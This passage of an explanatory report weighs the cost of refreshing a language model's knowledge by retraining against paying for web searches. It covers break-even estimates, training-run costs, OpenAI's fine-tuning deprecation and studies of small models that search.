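If R = $10 million, s = 5% and c = $0.026 (the price of one search with GPT-6.2 Sol), the refresh saves an average of 0.13 cents per question and breaks even after about 7.7 billion questions. The values of R and s are assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 billion |
| The refresh spares a search on 1% of questions | 38 billion |
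| The refresh spares a search on 20% of questions | 1.9 billion |
| Each search costs 1.1 cents (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 19 billion |
| Each search costs 7.4 cents (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 2.7 billion |
| The refresh costs $1 million | 0.8 billion |
| The refresh costs $500 million | 385 billion |

A service that answers a million questions a day would take 21 years to reach 7.7 billion, while one that answers 500 million a day would take about 15 days. On these assumptions, a $10 million refresh could be worth the money for the largest chat services.

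Several of the assumptions probably favor training too much, though. The list price of a search differs from what it costs the company to run. If a company that owns its index can run a search for a fifth of the list price, the break-even point rises to 38 billion questions. The share of searches that training makes unnecessary also shrinks over time, because the new facts go out of date and people mostly ask about what has happened since.

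The refresh may also save fewer searches than it should. Kale's models looked up most facts, even from *before* their cutoffs. The models that Öncel and colleagues trained on newer text still guessed on most questions about new events, so they would still need to search for those answers.

The formula leaves out the other benefits of training knowledge into a model, such as quicker answers and better search queries, because nobody has put a price on them.

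### What a training run costs

Is $10 million a reasonable price for a refresh? Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning the amount of computing into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip per hour

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu put this at 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

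A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. By that rule, continuing the pretraining of a model with 8 billion weights on 40 billion tokens, the largest model and dataset that Öncel and colleagues used, would cost only about $4,300. For $10 million, a company could train a model that uses a trillion weights for every token on about 740 billion tokens of new text. That is a lot of news, but only about a twentieth of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The $10 million would not cover repeating the post-training and safety tests, or the staff to do it.

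Training a new model from scratch costs far more. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and spending in AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments, generated training data and unreleased models.

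Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending when they went public, and the pattern was similar. MiniMax spent about 23% of its $141 million on final training runs, or roughly $32 million, and Z.ai spent about 12% of its $216 million, or roughly $27 million. Those sums cover several models each, and about 40% of MiniMax's probably went on a video model.

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. Developers seldom disclose these costs, and the estimates cover only some models. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In that study, hardware accounted for 47% to 67% of the cost of developing a model, staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for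 2% to 6%.

A company that only wanted fresher knowledge could repeat a recipe it already had, so it would pay for the final run and skip most of the experiments. At $500 million, the break-even point is still 385 billion questions. A service answering 500 million questions a day would take more than two years to get there, and the flagship models of 2025 and 2026 lasted between two and eight months.

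The largest companies can afford a refresh. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $10 million refresh would be about a thousandth of that quarter's bill. But a refresh also uses chips and people that could be working on a more capable model, which would have newer knowledge too. When a company is training that model anyway, R includes only the added cost of newer knowledge, so it is close to zero and the formula favours training.

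### Who gains and who pays

As models get cheaper, a larger share of the price of an answer goes to whoever runs the search. In the table of prices, that share is 11% with the most expensive model and 93% with the cheapest. Google is well placed because it owns both a leading search engine and a family of models. Switching search providers is risky for developers because the same model can do much worse with another company's search, as GPT-5.4 did with Tavily's. Publishers, whose pages supply the answers, get some of this money only if they have a licence or a way to charge crawlers.

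People who run models with published weights on their own computers pay no per-token fee, but they still need a search index. They can buy searches from an outside company, and the search fee may then be their largest cost per question after electricity and hardware. Or they can build an index, as Vuong and colleagues did to search a collection of 553 million documents. Such a collection is useful for research, but somebody has to keep crawling the web for it to cover this week's events.

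Developers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models are losing that option. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, points out that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option" in 2025. It attributes the change to stronger general models, which need less tailoring.

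Keeping GPT-4.1 current by training it on a thousand news articles a day, with 200 paraphrases of each as in Yamamoto and Kawahara's method, would cost $2,500 a day at OpenAI's price of $25 per million training tokens. This assumes 500 tokens per paraphrase. The same amount would pay for about 96,000 searches with GPT-6.2 Sol.

The loss is greater for developers who fine-tuned to change how a model behaves. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who creates fictional characters writes that prompts and retrieval aren't enough to give a model a consistent personality. Search can't supply one either, but developers can still fine-tune models with published weights.

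### Can a small model that looks things up replace a large one?

If search can supply facts, a model may not need to use its weights to store them. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy predicted that in 20 years people would have productive conversations with a model of only a billion weights. It might have to look up the answer to a factual question, but, in his words, "it knows that it doesn't know". Karpathy calls such a model a cognitive core, and Gawronsky argues in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* that the prediction has already come true. The software engineer Sean Goedecke asks whether a model of 3 billion weights or fewer could use all its weights for looking up information and reasoning about it. People could run a model that small on their own computers.

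Houliston and colleagues' proof that a small model can look up any number of facts supports the idea. Whether it works in practice depends on how well the model can find the right text and read it.

Small models can answer well from supplied passages if developers train them for it. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on about 3.25 million generated questions. Each question came with Wikipedia passages, including distractors, and worked reasoning that cited its sources. Sometimes the passages lacked the answer and the model had to decline. The trained models matched or beat general-purpose models two to six times their size at reasoning over the passages and at declining when the answer was missing. Those larger models had no more than about 4 billion weights, so the result does not show that a tiny model can match GPT-6.2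 Astra.

Savkin and colleagues also trained their models to put the supplied text above any information stored in their weights. When a passage claimed that Charles de Gaulle was the first president of the United States, the 1.7-billion-weight model named him as the first president. That is the right behaviour for a company's own files, but on the open web the model would have little defence against a false or outdated page.

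Finding the right text is harder for small models. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller versions of Qwen3 searched less than larger ones, although they had less stored knowledge, and often made up an answer. The version with 1.7 billion weights made 1.72 searches per question. After training on examples from the 32-billion-weight version, it made 1.89, while the larger model made 3.02. From those examples, the small model had learned to skip searches that the large model didn't need because it could answer from memory.

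Liu and colleagues then kept only the examples in which the large model looked up everything. The table gives each model a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of its answers match the expected ones.

| Test | 1.7B, no extra training | 1.7B, trained on all successful examples | 1.7B, trained to always search | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (combining two facts) | 50.6 | 53.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
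| HotpotQA (combining facts from Wikipedia) | 42.3 | 47.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Frames (harder, several sources) | 15.2 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (very hard to find) | 3.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

On the two easier tests, always searching brought the small model within three points of a model almost 20 times its size. On BrowseComp-Plus, always searching made no difference, and the large model scored twice as high as the small one. Hard searches require a good guess at where to look, which may come from stored knowledge.

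The results also suggest that a small model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it can answer without searching. When Liu and colleagues let the 1.7-billion-weight model answer the 10% of its queries it was most confident about from memory, its score fell by about 15 points. The 32-billion-weight model lost less than one point. These models date from 2025, and the confidence of newer small models may be more reliable, but Liu and colleagues conclude that for now a small model should always search.

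A small model that always searches can cost more to run than a large model that searches only when it needs to. The small model trained to always search made about 2.5 searches per question. At Claude Haiku 5.5's search fees and token prices, that would cost 2.7 cents per question, nearly all of it in search fees. GPT-6.2 Sol can write a 500-token answer from memory for half a cent. If Sol also made 2.5 searches for each question that required searching, the small model would be cheaper only if more than about a third of questions did. People who ask mostly about the news might easily exceed that share, but people who want help with essays or algebra would not.

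There is no search fee when the model searches documents that an organization already keeps, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's manuals. The small model's tendency to rely on whatever it reads also does less harm there, and someone is already responsible for keeping the documents up to date.
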